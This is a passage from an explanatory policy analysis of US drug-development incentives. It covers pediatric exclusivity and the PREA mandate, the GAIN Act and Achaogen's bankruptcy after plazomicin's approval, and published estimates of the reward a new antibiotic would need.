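Children's medical need affects a company's return from testing only through their share of the drug's sales, which is usually small. A company could lose money by testing a drug that many sick children depend on if its sales are only $50 million, and make a large profit by testing a best-seller that children rarely use.

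The profits in the table are probably too high, because a brand-name drug usually keeps some customers after generics arrive. Craven's *Study finds ‘substantial revenues’ for cancer drugs in granted pediatric exclusivity* (2024) describes research in which Sarpatwari and colleagues assume the brand would lose 55 percent of its market. On that assumption, the $1 billion drug would gain about $87 million, which is still ten times the after-tax cost of the trials.

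Children received only 133,000 of the 24 million US prescriptions for the diabetes drug Glucophage in 2000, and pediatricians wrote only 70,000 of the 11 million prescriptions for the blood pressure drug Vasotec. *Pediatric Exclusivity Provision of 1997* (2017), a student journal article that relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the added revenue from the extensions at an estimated $1 billion. Even 70,000 prescriptions are enough to make a trial in children worthwhile, but almost all of the added revenue came from adults.

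### What companies earned

Li and her co-authors started with 59 drugs for which companies had submitted pediatric data between 2002 and 2004, and chose one from each of nine areas of medicine. They used the companies' study reports and industry databases to estimate what the trials cost. In *Labeling changes and costs for clinical trials*, Sinha and colleagues (2018) studied 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012, and could estimate returns for 48 of them.

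| | Li and co-authors | Sinha and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 9 | 54 |
| Trials | 27 | 141 |
| Median cost of trials per drug | $12.3m | $36.4m |
| Median net return | $134.3m | $176.0m |
| Spread of net returns | −$8.9m to $507.9m (all drugs) | $47.0m to $404.1m (middle half) |
| Changes to drug labels | 8 of 9 drugs | 29 wider uses, 3 new uses, new safety information for 16 drugs |

The two cost figures are hard to compare, partly because the later one includes a 10 percent annual return on the money invested in the trials. Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, reports that the 141 trials cost $4.9 billion. That averages $91 million per drug, so some companies must have spent far more than the median.

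The reward had little to do with how much research a company did. In the study by Li and her co-authors, the maker of an antibiotic with sales of about $28 million a year spent $18.9 million on trials and lost $8.9 million. The maker of an acid reflux drug with sales of $3.8 billion a year spent about half as much on trials and gained $508 million.

The $134 million median overstates what a typical company earned. Five of the nine drugs had sales of more than $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of the original 59. Median sales for the 59 were $181 million, close to the middle row of the first table, where the company gains about $20 million. Li and colleagues also left out the cost of animal studies and developing forms of a drug that children can swallow.

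The larger sample doesn't have this bias toward best-sellers, and its median return was higher still. But it includes only drugs that earned the reward. Companies had probably declined many requests that looked unprofitable, so the high returns may partly reflect which requests they accepted.

Critics have proposed cutting the reward to three months. Li and her co-authors warn that companies might then stop testing drugs with modest sales, including some that are very important to children. But in their own estimates, all eight profitable drugs would still have made money with three months, and the antibiotic lost money either way. A reward of fixed length will be too generous for best-sellers or too small for minor drugs. Congress could avoid this by tying the length to sales.

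### Which drugs companies tested, and when

In *Examining Firm Responses to R&D Policy* (2018), the economists Mary Olson and Nina Yin (not the Yin who studied orphan drugs) found that companies were more likely to run pediatric studies for drugs with larger sales, but found little evidence that a drug's medical importance to children made a study more likely.

The FDA could in principle have corrected this through its choice of which studies to request, but *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, a conference version of the research that covers drugs approved from 1990 to 2007, concludes that it did not. The agency was more likely to send requests for drugs with high revenue, and its requests didn't increase the likelihood of studies of more common childhood diseases. Companies' influence over the requests may help explain this. According to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*,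 320 of the 394 written requests that the FDA had issued by August 2010 followed a proposal from a company.

Companies also favored older drugs, especially those with less than five years left on their patents. The six months are added to the end of a drug's protection no matter when the company does the studies, so it has little reason to hurry. At a discount rate of 8 percent, delaying a $12 million trial by eight years cuts its present cost to about $6.5 million. By then the company also knows how well the drug sells, and it has avoided the risk that bad results in children will frighten adult patients. It can't wait until the last moment, because the exclusivity statute requires the FDA to decide at least nine months before the protection expires. Even so, doctors may prescribe the drug to children without the data for most of its patent life.

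The four cancer drugs in Sarpatwari and colleagues' *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* did not earn pediatric exclusivity until 11 to 13 years after their first approval. The companies spent $156 million on the trials, and the estimated revenue from the extra months was about $1.2 billion, including $741 million for Jakafi and $42 million for Halaven. Only one of the four drugs was approved for use in children.

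### Better information and later generics

The case for pediatric exclusivity is that companies did the research. According to a count summarized in U.S. Pharmacist, a trade magazine, from 1998 through 2012 the FDA issued 401 requests, companies earned exclusivity on 189 drugs, and 173 of those gained new pediatric information on their labels. The FDA approved a new or wider pediatric use for 108. The 1994 appeal had failed, so it is hard to believe that companies would have done most of this work without an incentive.

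The studies also showed that some drugs didn't work in children. Li and her co-authors count 12 such drugs among the 59 submitted from 2002 to 2004, along with nine that had new safety information and five with changes in dose. An FDA advisory committee recommended the agency's most prominent warning for certain antidepressants because they increased suicidal thinking and behavior in young patients. Most of the evidence came from studies that companies had run to earn exclusivity. If only successful treatments had earned the reward, companies would have had little reason to look for such results.

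The written request also makes it harder for companies to collect the reward for irrelevant work. An orphan drug company designs its own trials and claims a tax credit on them, but here the FDA decides what it needs to know and checks that the company has provided that information. The company might still be rewarded for research it would have done anyway, because it must submit its results after receiving the request, but the FDA doesn't say in its explanation that the studies must also start after it.

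Insurers and patients pay for the research by waiting six months longer for generics. The $1 billion drug from the earlier example costs them $450 million over six months, after discounts. If generics would have replaced it at a fifth of that cost, the delay costs insurers and patients $360 million, or $30 for every dollar spent on a $12 million set of trials. Generic prices vary, and generics don't take the whole market at once, but the delay would cost more than the trials even if generics saved much less.

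Knowledge Ecology International's *Letter to FDA on the Cost to the Public* objects to this mismatch and says that companies regularly lobby the FDA to request studies. Sinha and his co-authors suggest that the government fund the studies directly or pay companies a fixed amount for each study they complete. Either would cost the public much less than exclusivity does for a best-selling drug, and could make it worthwhile to study drugs with small sales. But Congress would have to find the money, while exclusivity and vouchers need no appropriation.

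### Requiring the studies instead

In December 1998, the FDA also issued a rule requiring companies to test drugs in children, with no reward for doing so. A federal court decided in October 2002 that the agency had exceeded its authority. Congress then gave it that authority in December 2003 through the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA).

PREA applies when a company seeks approval for a drug with a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking it. The company must study the drug in children, regardless of sales, unless the FDA waives or postpones the requirement. Karst (2026), in *The Dark Side of PREA*, reports that the FDA has assessed 541 products under the law since 2012. He also objects that the studies can make a profitable drug unprofitable, which is a serious concern for drugs with small markets.

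The mandate has large gaps. It generally exempts drugs for uses with an orphan designation, although since August 2020 companies have had to study some new adult cancer drugs in children if the drug's target matters in a childhood cancer. The FDA also waives the requirement for many drugs that children later take. *Post Approval Pediatric Use of Drugs Granted Waivers from Pediatric Testing* found that, within three years of approval, children had taken 147 of 291 drugs with waivers. PREA lets the FDA order studies of a drug already on the market if the company declines a written request, but PharmExec's *Kid Tested, Government Approved* cites a senator's 2007 statement that the agency had never used this complicated power.

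Companies have often been late to finish required pediatric studies. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed the studies that the FDA required for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 55 percent, but only 24 percent by the original deadline. Labels gained a pediatric use an average of 5.7 years after approval, but took 8.3 years to gain a statement that the drug was unsafe or had no benefit in children. Companies may move more slowly when the results are unfavorable, though some of those trials may also have been harder to run.

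The reward's completion rate isn't clearly better than the mandate's. By 2012 companies had earned exclusivity on 189 drugs from 401 requests, or 47 percent. Some requests were still recent, and the two schemes cover different drugs, so these figures can't show which works better. But they suggest that a mandate can produce a lot of research without delaying generics, even with little enforcement.

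### Paying for studies the law already requires

Companies can collect the reward for studies they already have to do. Until 2012, the exclusivity statute expressly counted a study required by another law if it met the reward's conditions, and companies can still propose a required trial as the basis for a written request. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* breaks down 273 studies that companies completed between September 2007 and June 2010. Of these, 151 fell under PREA alone, 51 under the reward scheme alone, and 71 under both. So PREA already required 58 percent of the studies in the reward scheme.

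The reward produces no extra research when the company would have completed a required study on time anyway. It can help when the company would otherwise have finished late or not at all, which must sometimes be the case given the record of missed deadlines. But six months of a best-selling drug's revenue is a lot to pay to get a study finished on time, and a fine for lateness could do the same without delaying generics. The reward is easier to justify for studies the mandate doesn't cover, such as those of older drugs or of childhood diseases outside the company's application.

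Under the FDA's *Pediatric Drug Development* (2023), which was still a draft in March 2026, the agency would stop issuing written requests solely for studies that PREA requires. RAPS's *Commenters push back on FDA's plans for PREA compliance* quotes the FDA's reasoning that the mandate has increased pediatric labeling "even without the added incentive." The article also reports that most commenters expected the change to reduce the number of pediatric studies.

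Congress strengthened the mandate in February 2026, in the same law that renewed the childhood vouchers. Previously, the FDA could publish a letter naming a company that missed its deadline, seek a court injunction, or seize the drug, though seizure is unlikely when adults depend on the drug. The FDA can now also pursue fines and criminal penalties if the company has shown a lack of due diligence, but it must first send the company a letter and give it 45 days to respond.

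Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act* adds that the FDA will be able to require pediatric studies of certain combinations of cancer drugs if the application is submitted more than three years after the law passed.

The new penalties don't apply to a drug that its maker has stopped selling, so a company may withdraw a drug that earns too little to justify the studies. Karst also describes how a company might avoid the studies and keep selling the drug. PREA doesn't cover applications for generics, so the company could win approval for a generic copy of its own drug and then withdraw the original. He knows of no company that has done this.

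## The GAIN Act, public grants and the bankruptcy of Achaogen

Six more months of exclusivity are very valuable for a drug that sells $1 billion a year, but hardly any antibiotic sells that much. *The Next Frontier*, a 2025 review, puts peak sales for most antibiotics at $100 million to $500 million a year. In 2012 Congress offered longer exclusivity for new antibiotics in the Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act. Federal agencies were also paying part of the cost of developing new antibiotics. Achaogen, a small California company, received both. It won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

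### Why new antibiotics earn so little

Doctors hold powerful new antibiotics in reserve, and patients who need one take it only briefly. Achaogen's drug, plazomicin, cost about $5,000 per course. At that price, a company would have to sell 60,000 courses a year to bring in $300 million. An orphan drug priced at $100,000 a year would bring in the same amount from only 3,000 patients, many of whom would still be taking it the next year.

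Hospitals also have a financial reason to prefer older drugs. Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed sum for a patient's stay, based on the diagnosis, and the hospital buys the drugs out of that sum. In 2019, plazomicin had a wholesale price of $945 a day, compared with $56 for colistin, an old antibiotic that can damage the kidneys (Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*, 2024). Over five days, plazomicin would cost the hospital about $4,400 more. Medicare makes add-on payments for some new treatments, including certain antibiotics. But these are unlikely to raise a developer's revenue much when the drug sells in such small quantities, according to *Challenges and opportunities for incentivising antibiotic research and development in Europe*.

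Buyers may also doubt that the new drug is better. Companies usually test an antibiotic in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that it is not much worse than an existing drug. Such a trial needs fewer patients than one designed to prove superiority. According to Xconomy's *Antibiotic Development* (2020), developers told GAO that without proof of superiority they struggle to persuade hospitals to use the new drug, particularly if it costs more.

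Darrow and Powers (2025), in *Antimicrobial Resistance*, think this lack of evidence largely explains the poor sales. In their view, doctors can already get the new drugs but have little reason to believe they help patients more than cheaper ones, and infections that resist every available drug are rare. They cite an estimate that for every person who dies with a highly resistant infection, 17 die with infections that standard antibiotics can still treat. But a reserve antibiotic also provides insurance against future resistance, a benefit that trials in today's patients can't measure.

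The FDA approved 29 new antibiotics in the 1980s and only nine in the 2000s. Pfizer closed its main antibiotic research facility in 2011. One of its vice presidents blamed the closure on poor returns, but also on scientific failures and the lack of a clear route to approval. Higher payments alone would not have solved the scientific problem.

### What the GAIN Act offers

To get GAIN's benefits, a company asks the FDA to designate its drug a qualified infectious disease product. *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers* quotes the legal definition, which covers antibacterial and antifungal drugs intended to treat serious or life-threatening infections, "including" those caused by resistant microbes. A drug can therefore qualify even if existing antibiotics cure the infection, and it doesn't have to work in a new way or do better than older drugs.

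GAO's *Antibiotics* (2017) describes the designation's benefits. A designated drug gets five extra years of exclusivity on approval, so a new chemical entity gets ten years instead of five and an orphan drug twelve instead of seven. The FDA also gives the first application for the drug priority review, which antibiotics had not typically received before. On request, it grants fast track status, which lets the company consult the agency more often and submit its application in parts.

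Exclusivity runs at the same time as patents, so the added years give no extra protection to a drug that reaches the market with at least ten years of patent life left, as *The future of antibiotics* explains. Several companies told GAO that the extra exclusivity might not encourage new antibiotics because it was unlikely to outlast a typical new drug's patent.

Even an extension that outlasted the patent would be worth little, because the money would arrive late. Suppose the five years always began after ten years of protection and added $20 million a year to the company's profit. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the added profit in years 11 to 15 would be worth about $29 million at launch. For a drug with no patent, GAIN protects years 6 to 10, and the same yearly profit would be worth about $47 million. The table also shows the value to a company about to start human trials, assuming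 nine years to approval and a one-in-five chance of success.

| When the extra $20m a year arrives | Value at launch | Value at the start of human trials, if the drug succeeds | Value allowing for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | $76m | $32m | $6.4m |
| Years 6 to 10 | $47m | $20m | $4.0m |
| Years 11 to 15 | $29m | $12m | $2.5m |

Another $4 million will rarely persuade a company to begin a project that costs $200 million. The extra exclusivity is worth more to a company whose drug is close to approval, as with priority review vouchers. Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimate that five more years of exclusivity would raise the lifetime revenue of anti-infective drugs by about 12 percent on average. For a drug that would otherwise bring in $250 million over its lifetime, that is $30 million.

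GAIN can matter more for an old compound without a patent. Doctors in some European countries and Japan have used an intravenous form of the antibiotic fosfomycin since the 1970s, but nobody had developed it for the United States when a startup called Zavante took it up in 2013. Zavante's chief executive said that without GAIN, the drug would have had only three years of protection and the company could not have developed it.

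### Whether GAIN brought new antibiotics

The FDA granted 101 of the 109 requests for the designation that it received up to the end of 2015. These covered 56 drugs, some for more than one infection. By October 2016 the FDA had approved six designated drugs, but all six were already in the later stages of development when Congress passed the Act.

All ten companies in GAO's study said that closer contact with the FDA or faster review had helped them, and three small ones said the designation had helped them continue their antibiotic programs. GAO noted that the ten companies might not be typical. It concluded that it was too soon to tell whether GAIN had led to new drugs, since a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop.

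By September 2017 the FDA had granted 147 designations, about half of them for novel drugs, and approved 12 designated products. None of the 12 had a new mechanism of action, according to the Pink Sheet's *Antibiotic Development*. A new mechanism matters because bacteria resistant to one antibiotic can often resist others that work the same way. FDAnews' *FDA Urges Congress to Re-Evaluate GAIN Act to Address Unmet Antibacterial Needs* reports that the agency suggested refocusing the Act on novel drugs. The eligibility rules described in *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives*, a 2026 review, still don't require novelty.

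In 2020 Darrow and Kesselheim called the Act's results disappointing, mainly because so few designated drugs worked in a new way. Kong and Zhao object that this measure leaves out useful advances such as new combinations of drugs and new uses for old ones. Antibiotic development had also been declining for decades, so even a disappointing number of new drugs could be more than there would have been without the Act.

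Kong and Zhao tried to measure GAIN's effect by comparing antibiotics and antifungals, which qualify for it, with antivirals and vaccines, which don't, from 2005 to 2019. Patent applications for the eligible drugs rose by 47 percent relative to the comparison group. New phase 3 trials rose by about 85 percent, although this estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Laboratory and animal studies were up by about a third in 2019 but showed no significant increase over the whole period. They found no clear change in earlier-phase human trials or in the number of drugs reaching the market.

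The increase in phase 3 trials is the most relevant result, since a company can file more patents without doing more research. The increase was largest among drugs with patents 10 to 20 years old, which had little patent protection left and so stood to gain most from longer exclusivity. That makes it more likely that exclusivity caused at least part of the increase.

Exclusivity probably doesn't account for the whole 85 percent rise in trials, which would be a very large response to a 12 percent gain in revenue. The Act also required the FDA to revise its advice on antibiotic trials. In 2013, for example, the agency said that one good trial with supporting evidence could be enough for a skin infection drug, while its earlier draft had recommended at least two. Cheaper trials and faster reviews would also have encouraged companies, and public agencies were helping to pay for some late-stage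 trials, including Achaogen's.

Kong and Zhao suggest that companies may have revived projects that had stalled around phase 2. Orphan drug incentives and priority review vouchers also seem to have most clearly affected compounds that companies already had.

### How Achaogen paid for plazomicin

Achaogen developed plazomicin by modifying sisomicin, an older antibiotic. It hoped the drug would work against carbapenem-resistant Enterobacteriaceae (CRE). These gut bacteria survive carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors often save for serious infections. The US government was interested because new antibiotics could also help in a biological attack.

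Achaogen's main public funder for the final trials was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that pays companies to develop treatments for biological attacks, pandemics and similar emergencies. Near the end, Achaogen also won a small award from CARB-X, an international fund for early-stage antibiotic research. The table shows Achaogen's main funding sources, as reported by Wells et al.

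| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First venture capital round | 2004 | $15.7m |
| Later venture capital rounds | 2006–2013 | $101m |
| US government agencies | 2006–2013 | $106m |
| Wellcome, a charitable foundation | 2009–2010 | $13.6m |
| First public sale of shares | 2014 | $74m |
| BARDA, for phase 3 | 2014–2018 | $96m |
| Later share sales | 2015–2018 | $287m |
| Gates Foundation investment | 2017 | $10m |
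| CARB-X | 2018 | $1.3m of a $2.4m award |
| Last share sale | February 2019 | $13.6m |

Public funders provided about $203 million, or 26 percent of the total, and private investors and lenders provided 71 percent. The CARB-X award was unrelated to plazomicin's failure because it funded a different antibiotic of the same class (CIDRAP News, *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline*, 2019).

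Plazomicin entered phase 1 trials in 2009 and completed phase 2 in 2012. The FDA gave it a GAIN designation in December 2014. Achaogen then ran a large trial called EPIC in patients with complicated urinary tract infections, and plazomicin proved non-inferior to standard treatment. In a smaller trial, CARE, the company compared plazomicin with colistin, each combined with other drugs, in patients with serious CRE infections. This use would have set plazomicin apart from cheaper drugs, but Achaogen could not enroll enough patients.

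In June 2018 the FDA approved plazomicin for adults with complicated urinary tract infections who had few or no other treatment options. It refused to approve the drug for the CRE infections studied in the smaller trial because there was too little data. Achaogen appealed under a pathway that Congress had created in 2016 for antibiotics with few potential patients, but the FDA did not change its decision.

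### From launch to bankruptcy

Achaogen began selling plazomicin as Zemdri in July 2018. By the end of the year the drug had brought in $800,000, equal to about 160 courses at the launch price. In 2014 a financial analyst had forecast US revenue of $63 million after approval.

The company's costs were highest as it was trying to launch the drug. In 2018 it spent $103 million on research and development and $71 million on general and administrative costs, which included building a marketing and sales operation. The FDA had attached ten conditions to the approval, including two studies in children, five years of monitoring for resistance and a test to measure the drug in patients' blood. An Achaogen executive later put the cost of the regulatory commitments, monitoring and development of laboratory tests at $35 million for one approved use. The company also expected to pay a manufacturer $43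 million between 2020 and 2024.

At the end of July 2018, Achaogen announced that it would cut 80 jobs, about 28 percent of its staff, according to Xconomy's *Achaogen Eyes Sale in Bankruptcy Auction a Year After FDA Approval*. The cuts eventually reached the sales force. Wells and her co-authors found that the remaining staff could cover only 70 percent of the hospitals and other customers already buying plazomicin.

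Achaogen's cash fell from $145 million to $31 million during 2018. In December its lender, Silicon Valley Bank, blocked access to $25 million of what remained and tightened the conditions on its loan. Achaogen hoped the $13.6 million it raised in February 2019 would last another quarter. On April 15, Achaogen (2019) announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and planned to sell its business.

The Indian company Cipla bought rights to plazomicin later that year and withdrew the application for European approval in 2020. In January 2020 the Chinese company Xuanzhu paid $4.5 million for the Chinese rights, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2020) reports. Wells and her co-authors found that neither buyer had made the drug widely available.

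### Why plazomicin did not sell

The simplest explanation is that there was hardly any market for a drug like plazomicin. Achaogen would have had to sell about 14,000 courses a year at the launch price just to cover its general and administrative spending. Even the $63 million the analyst forecast would not have covered it. The company could have cut that spending after the launch, but it would then have had fewer people to persuade hospitals to use an unfamiliar and expensive drug.

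The narrow approval made matters worse, because Achaogen could not promote plazomicin for the CRE infections where doctors most needed new options. But the shortage of patients that shrank the market had also undermined the trial. A broader approval would have helped, but Achaogen would still have had to compete with two other new drugs active against CRE that were already on the market at similar prices, one of them since 2015.

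Darrow and Powers would put more weight on the missing evidence. A hospital deciding whether to stock plazomicin knew it was about as good as standard treatment for urinary infections, but had little proof that it saved patients with CRE. Paying more for each dose would not have provided that proof, but a grant for a larger trial might have, if the company could have found enough patients.

Achaogen also made some poor choices. It relied on a loan that gave the bank considerable control of the company if sales disappointed, and it cut staff while trying to establish a new drug. Early hopes for the price were far too high, since a panel in 2013 had suggested that antibiotics for resistant infections might be worth $15,000 a course. The price it finally chose was more reasonable, slightly less per day than the two competing drugs.

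These choices probably affected when Achaogen failed more than whether it did. The companies that bought plazomicin out of bankruptcy didn't have to repay its development costs or Achaogen's debts, but still didn't sell it widely. If Achaogen's main problem had been bad management, a new owner should have had a good chance of profiting from the drug.

Other small antibiotic companies failed with different products. Melinta Therapeutics could spread the cost of a sales force across four marketed antibiotics, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2019, partly because it had borrowed heavily to buy three of them. Tetraphase won approval in August 2018 for an antibiotic against complicated abdominal infections, after the drug had failed in a trial for urinary infections. La Jolla Pharmaceutical bought Tetraphase in 2020 for $43 million up front, much less than investors had put into it.

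Wells and her co-authors note that most small companies behind an antibacterial drug approved since 2010 have gone bankrupt or been sold at a loss. The most convincing common cause is low demand for new antibiotics, whether that comes from the way hospitals pay for them or from weak evidence that they help. One company's mistakes can't explain the pattern, and narrow approvals don't fully explain it, since the drugs had approvals for several kinds of infection.

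### What grants could pay for

Public grants helped Achaogen take plazomicin from the laboratory to FDA approval, a stage most drugs fail to reach. In 2019 the World Health Organization added it to the antibiotics it recommends reserving for resistant infections. Nobody knows whether private investors would have funded the whole project alone, but the government paid a quarter of the cost of developing a drug with unusually poor commercial prospects.

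The grants could not make plazomicin worth selling. Even if the government had paid for all of plazomicin's development up to approval, Achaogen would still have needed a sales force, a manufacturer and money for the studies the FDA required. The drug brought in less than $1 million in its first six months. A company can afford to keep selling an approved drug only if future sales will cover future costs, regardless of what was spent on development.

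A grant program can also discourage private investment if the companies it helps reach the market then fail. Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into Achaogen alongside the government and lost most of it. BioCentury's *Achaogen files for bankruptcy amid continued headwinds for antibiotic developers* reports that several other antibiotic companies had lost more than half their value over the previous year. Small companies now develop most new antibiotics, and many have no other product to support them. If their investors leave, grants have to cover a larger share of the cost of the next drug.

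A government could give companies further grants in the years after approval to cover their costs, including required studies and manufacturing. It could also pay companies for making an antibiotic available, so that their income doesn't depend on how much of it doctors prescribe. Members of Congress introduced bills to do this in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but none became law. Wells and her co-authors warn that a single payment at approval may not be enough, because a small company needs money throughout the launch.

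Public funding for early research has continued, but the supply of new drugs remains small. In 2022 BARDA agreed to give CARB-X up to $300 million over ten years, depending on future budgets. The World Health Organization counted 90 antibacterial products in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, and *Antibiotic Resistance and the Return to a Pre-Antibiotic Era*, a 2026 review, still describes the pipeline as dangerously thin. Many of the drugs now in trials belong to small companies that will face the same costs after approval as Achaogen did.

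## How large a reward a new antibiotic needs

If a government offers too small a reward for antibiotics that doctors will rarely use, companies won't start new projects to develop them, although a company that has almost finished a project can still collect the reward. Estimates of the reward needed, published since 2014, run from about $900 million to more than $4 billion per drug. They differ mainly in their assumptions about sales, costs after approval, and how far along a drug is when the company decides whether to go ahead.

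### What the reward has to cover

A company compares the cost still ahead of it with the income it will get if the drug succeeds. It multiplies that income by the chance of success, and then by a discount factor, because money that arrives years from now is worth less today. Suppose *R* is the reward and *S* is the value at launch of all future sales, after the cost of making and selling the drug. If *p* is the chance of success, *d* the discount factor and *C* the remaining cost in today's money, the company breaks even when

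(*R* + *S*) × *p* × *d* = *C*.

The smallest reward that will persuade it is therefore

*R* = *C* / (*p* × *d*) − *S*.

Suppose a company near the start of development expects to spend $300 million on a drug with a 15 percent chance of success. If the drug succeeds, its sales will be worth $200 million at launch. With launch nearly eight years away and a discount rate of 11 percent a year, the discount factor is 0.45. To break even, the company needs a successful drug to be worth $300 million divided by 0.15 and then by 0.45, or about $4.4 billion at launch. Sales provide $200 million of that, so the reward must be about $4.2 billion.

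A second company has a similar drug already in trials. The company must still spend $100 million on the drug, which has a 25 percent chance of success. Launch is about five years away, so the discount factor is 0.6. The company needs about $670 million in total, so a reward of about $470 million is enough.

### Why the stage of development matters so much

The second company needs only a ninth of the first company's reward, although its chance of success is less than twice as high. The table starts with the first company's numbers and changes one at a time.

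| Case | Cost still to come | Chance of success | Discount factor | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | $300m | 15% | 0.45 | $4.24bn |
| Lower cost only | $100m | 15% | 0.45 | $1.28bn |
| Better chance only | $300m | 25% | 0.45 | $2.47bn |
| Earlier launch only | $300m | 15% | 0.6 | $3.13bn |
| Second company | $100m | 25% | 0.6 | $0.47bn |

The lower cost matters most. The second company ignores what it has already spent, because stopping wouldn't recover that money. The effects of the three advantages also multiply.

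A government that offers $470 million will get the second company to finish its drug. The first company would expect to receive about $45 million in today's money for a project that costs $300 million, so it won't begin. That reward might therefore bring a few approvals over the next several years, with no new projects to follow them. A reward of $4.2 billion would persuade both companies, but the second would expect to make $570 million more than it needed.

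Grants can reduce the reward that an early project needs. If a funder pays $200 million of the first company's $300 million, the necessary reward falls by almost $3 billion. The company would value the grant and the extra reward equally, but one might cost the government more than the other, because the government can usually borrow more cheaply than a drug company can raise money. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a 15 percent chance of paying the extra $3 billion in eight years costs the government about $350 million today. The $200 million grant is cheaper, provided the funder can pick projects as well as the companies can.

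### The published estimates

In *Analytical Framework for Examining the Value of Antibacterial Products*, a 2014 report for the US health department, Sertkaya, Eyraud and colleagues applied this method to six kinds of infection. They considered a company about to begin laboratory and animal studies, and discounted its income at 11 percent a year. With no new incentive, the expected value of developing an antibiotic ranged from a loss of $4.5 million for pneumonia caught in a hospital to a gain of $37.4 million for pneumonia caught elsewhere.

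They assumed that a company would want an expected value of at least $100 million before starting. They call this "somewhat arbitrary," although some of the experts they interviewed named it as the tipping point for smaller companies. To reach it, a company developing a drug for skin infections would need $919 million in payments spread over five stages, including $495 million after phase 3 and $124 million on approval. The total for each of the six infections is between $868 million and $1.23 billion.

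They also tested other incentives and found that no extension of patent life was enough for any of the six infections, because the extra sales would come too late. For three of the infections, even free capital would not have been enough.

The payments would come on top of ordinary sales, and the sales forecasts now look far too high. For skin infections, Sertkaya and colleagues started from a market of $6.6 billion a year and gave the new drug an expected share of 18 percent by its tenth year, or about $1.2 billion. They based the growth in sales on Cubicin, which according to Healthcare Economist is one of only two antibacterial drugs launched since 2000 to reach $1 billion in yearly sales.

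The next major estimate came from DRIVE-AB, a European consortium of 16 public-sector partners and seven drug companies. Its final report, *Revitalizing the antibiotic pipeline* (Årdal, Findlay and colleagues, 2018), recommended a market entry reward, a sum that governments pay for an approved antibiotic in addition to its sales revenue. The report proposed $1 billion for each innovative drug, in five yearly payments of $200 million. In the consortium's simulation, rewards of $800 million to $1.5 billion led to 16 to 20 innovative antibiotics over 30 years, compared with about four if governments continued only their existing grants.

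If a $1 billion reward for each new antibiotic led to 18 antibiotics, and four would have been developed anyway, governments would pay $18 billion for 14 additional drugs, or about $1.3 billion each. That excludes the extra $250 million a year in grants that the report recommended. The simulation can't show that companies would respond this way, because its results depend on assumed costs, sales and investment decisions.

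Outterson (2021), *Estimating The Appropriate Size Of Global Pull Incentives For Antibacterial Medicines*, estimated much larger sums. Kevin Outterson, a law professor, had helped write both earlier reports and was then running CARB-X, the fund that gave Achaogen its last grant. His model follows a drug for 26 years, from early laboratory work until generic copies arrive.

He estimated the size of two kinds of reward. A company receives a market entry reward in a single year and still earns money from sales. A ten-year subscription replaces sales revenue entirely, so the company must supply as much of the drug as subscribers need at no extra charge. The table compares his results with the earlier ones.

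| Estimate | Type of reward | When the company decides | Amount per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues, 2014 | Staged payments plus sales (skin infections) | Start of laboratory and animal studies | $0.9bn |
| Årdal and colleagues, 2018 | Five yearly payments plus sales | Various stages | $1bn |
| Outterson, 2021 | One payment plus sales | Start of development | $2.2bn ($1.5bn–$4.8bn) |
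| Outterson, 2021 | One payment plus sales | Start of phase 2 | $1.6bn ($0.9bn–$2.6bn) |
| Outterson, 2021 | Ten-year subscription, no sales revenue | Start of development | $4.2bn ($3.3bn–$8.9bn) |
| Outterson, 2021 | Ten-year subscription, no sales revenue | Start of phase 2 | $3.1bn ($2.2bn–$4.8bn) |

In a newsletter about the study, Outterson (2021) says the earlier reports, including his own, overestimated sales and the success rate of laboratory research, and underestimated the cost of manufacturing and of meeting obligations after approval. Achaogen's experience supports him on sales and costs after approval.

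Much of the difference between the $3.1 billion subscription and the $1.6 billion single payment comes from timing. The subscription pays $310 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 11 percent, those payments are worth about $1.8 billion at launch. Under the single payment, hospitals also still have to buy the drug, and the $1.6 billion doesn't include that cost.

Outterson prefers a figure of $3.1 billion, which assumes that a company acquires a drug ready for phase 2 trials. OHE's *Incentivising New Antibiotics* uses $4.2 billion for the same type of subscription so that the payment covers all of development. The lower figure is reasonable only if somebody else, such as a grant program, keeps paying for the early work. Outterson recommends continuing those grants, and he would subtract any grants for a drug's clinical development from its reward.

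A later study, *Antimicrobial Drugs Market Returns Analysis* (Sertkaya, Franz and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the reward could be somewhat smaller. It puts the average cost of developing an antimicrobial drug, *C* / (*p* × *d*) in the formula, at $1.5 billion, including failed projects and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. With sales worth $200 million, a company would need a single payment of about $1.3 billion. If selling the drug cost $200 million more than it brought in, it would need $1.7 billion.

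The second assumption may be closer to recent experience. The antimicrobials that the 2022 study ranked highest for added clinical benefit brought in an average of only $42 million worldwide in their first nine quarters, compared with $1 billion for the highest-ranked cancer drugs. A payment of $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion is around the bottom of Outterson's range for a company deciding at the start, and well below the $4.4 billion that the first company in the worked example needed. That company's project is therefore unusually expensive.

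None of these estimates is precise, but a reward in the low billions of dollars seems more realistic than the $1 billion most earlier reports recommended. The 2014 and 2018 figures assumed that a new antibiotic would earn a good deal from sales, but recent antibiotics have not.

### Relying on companies' figures

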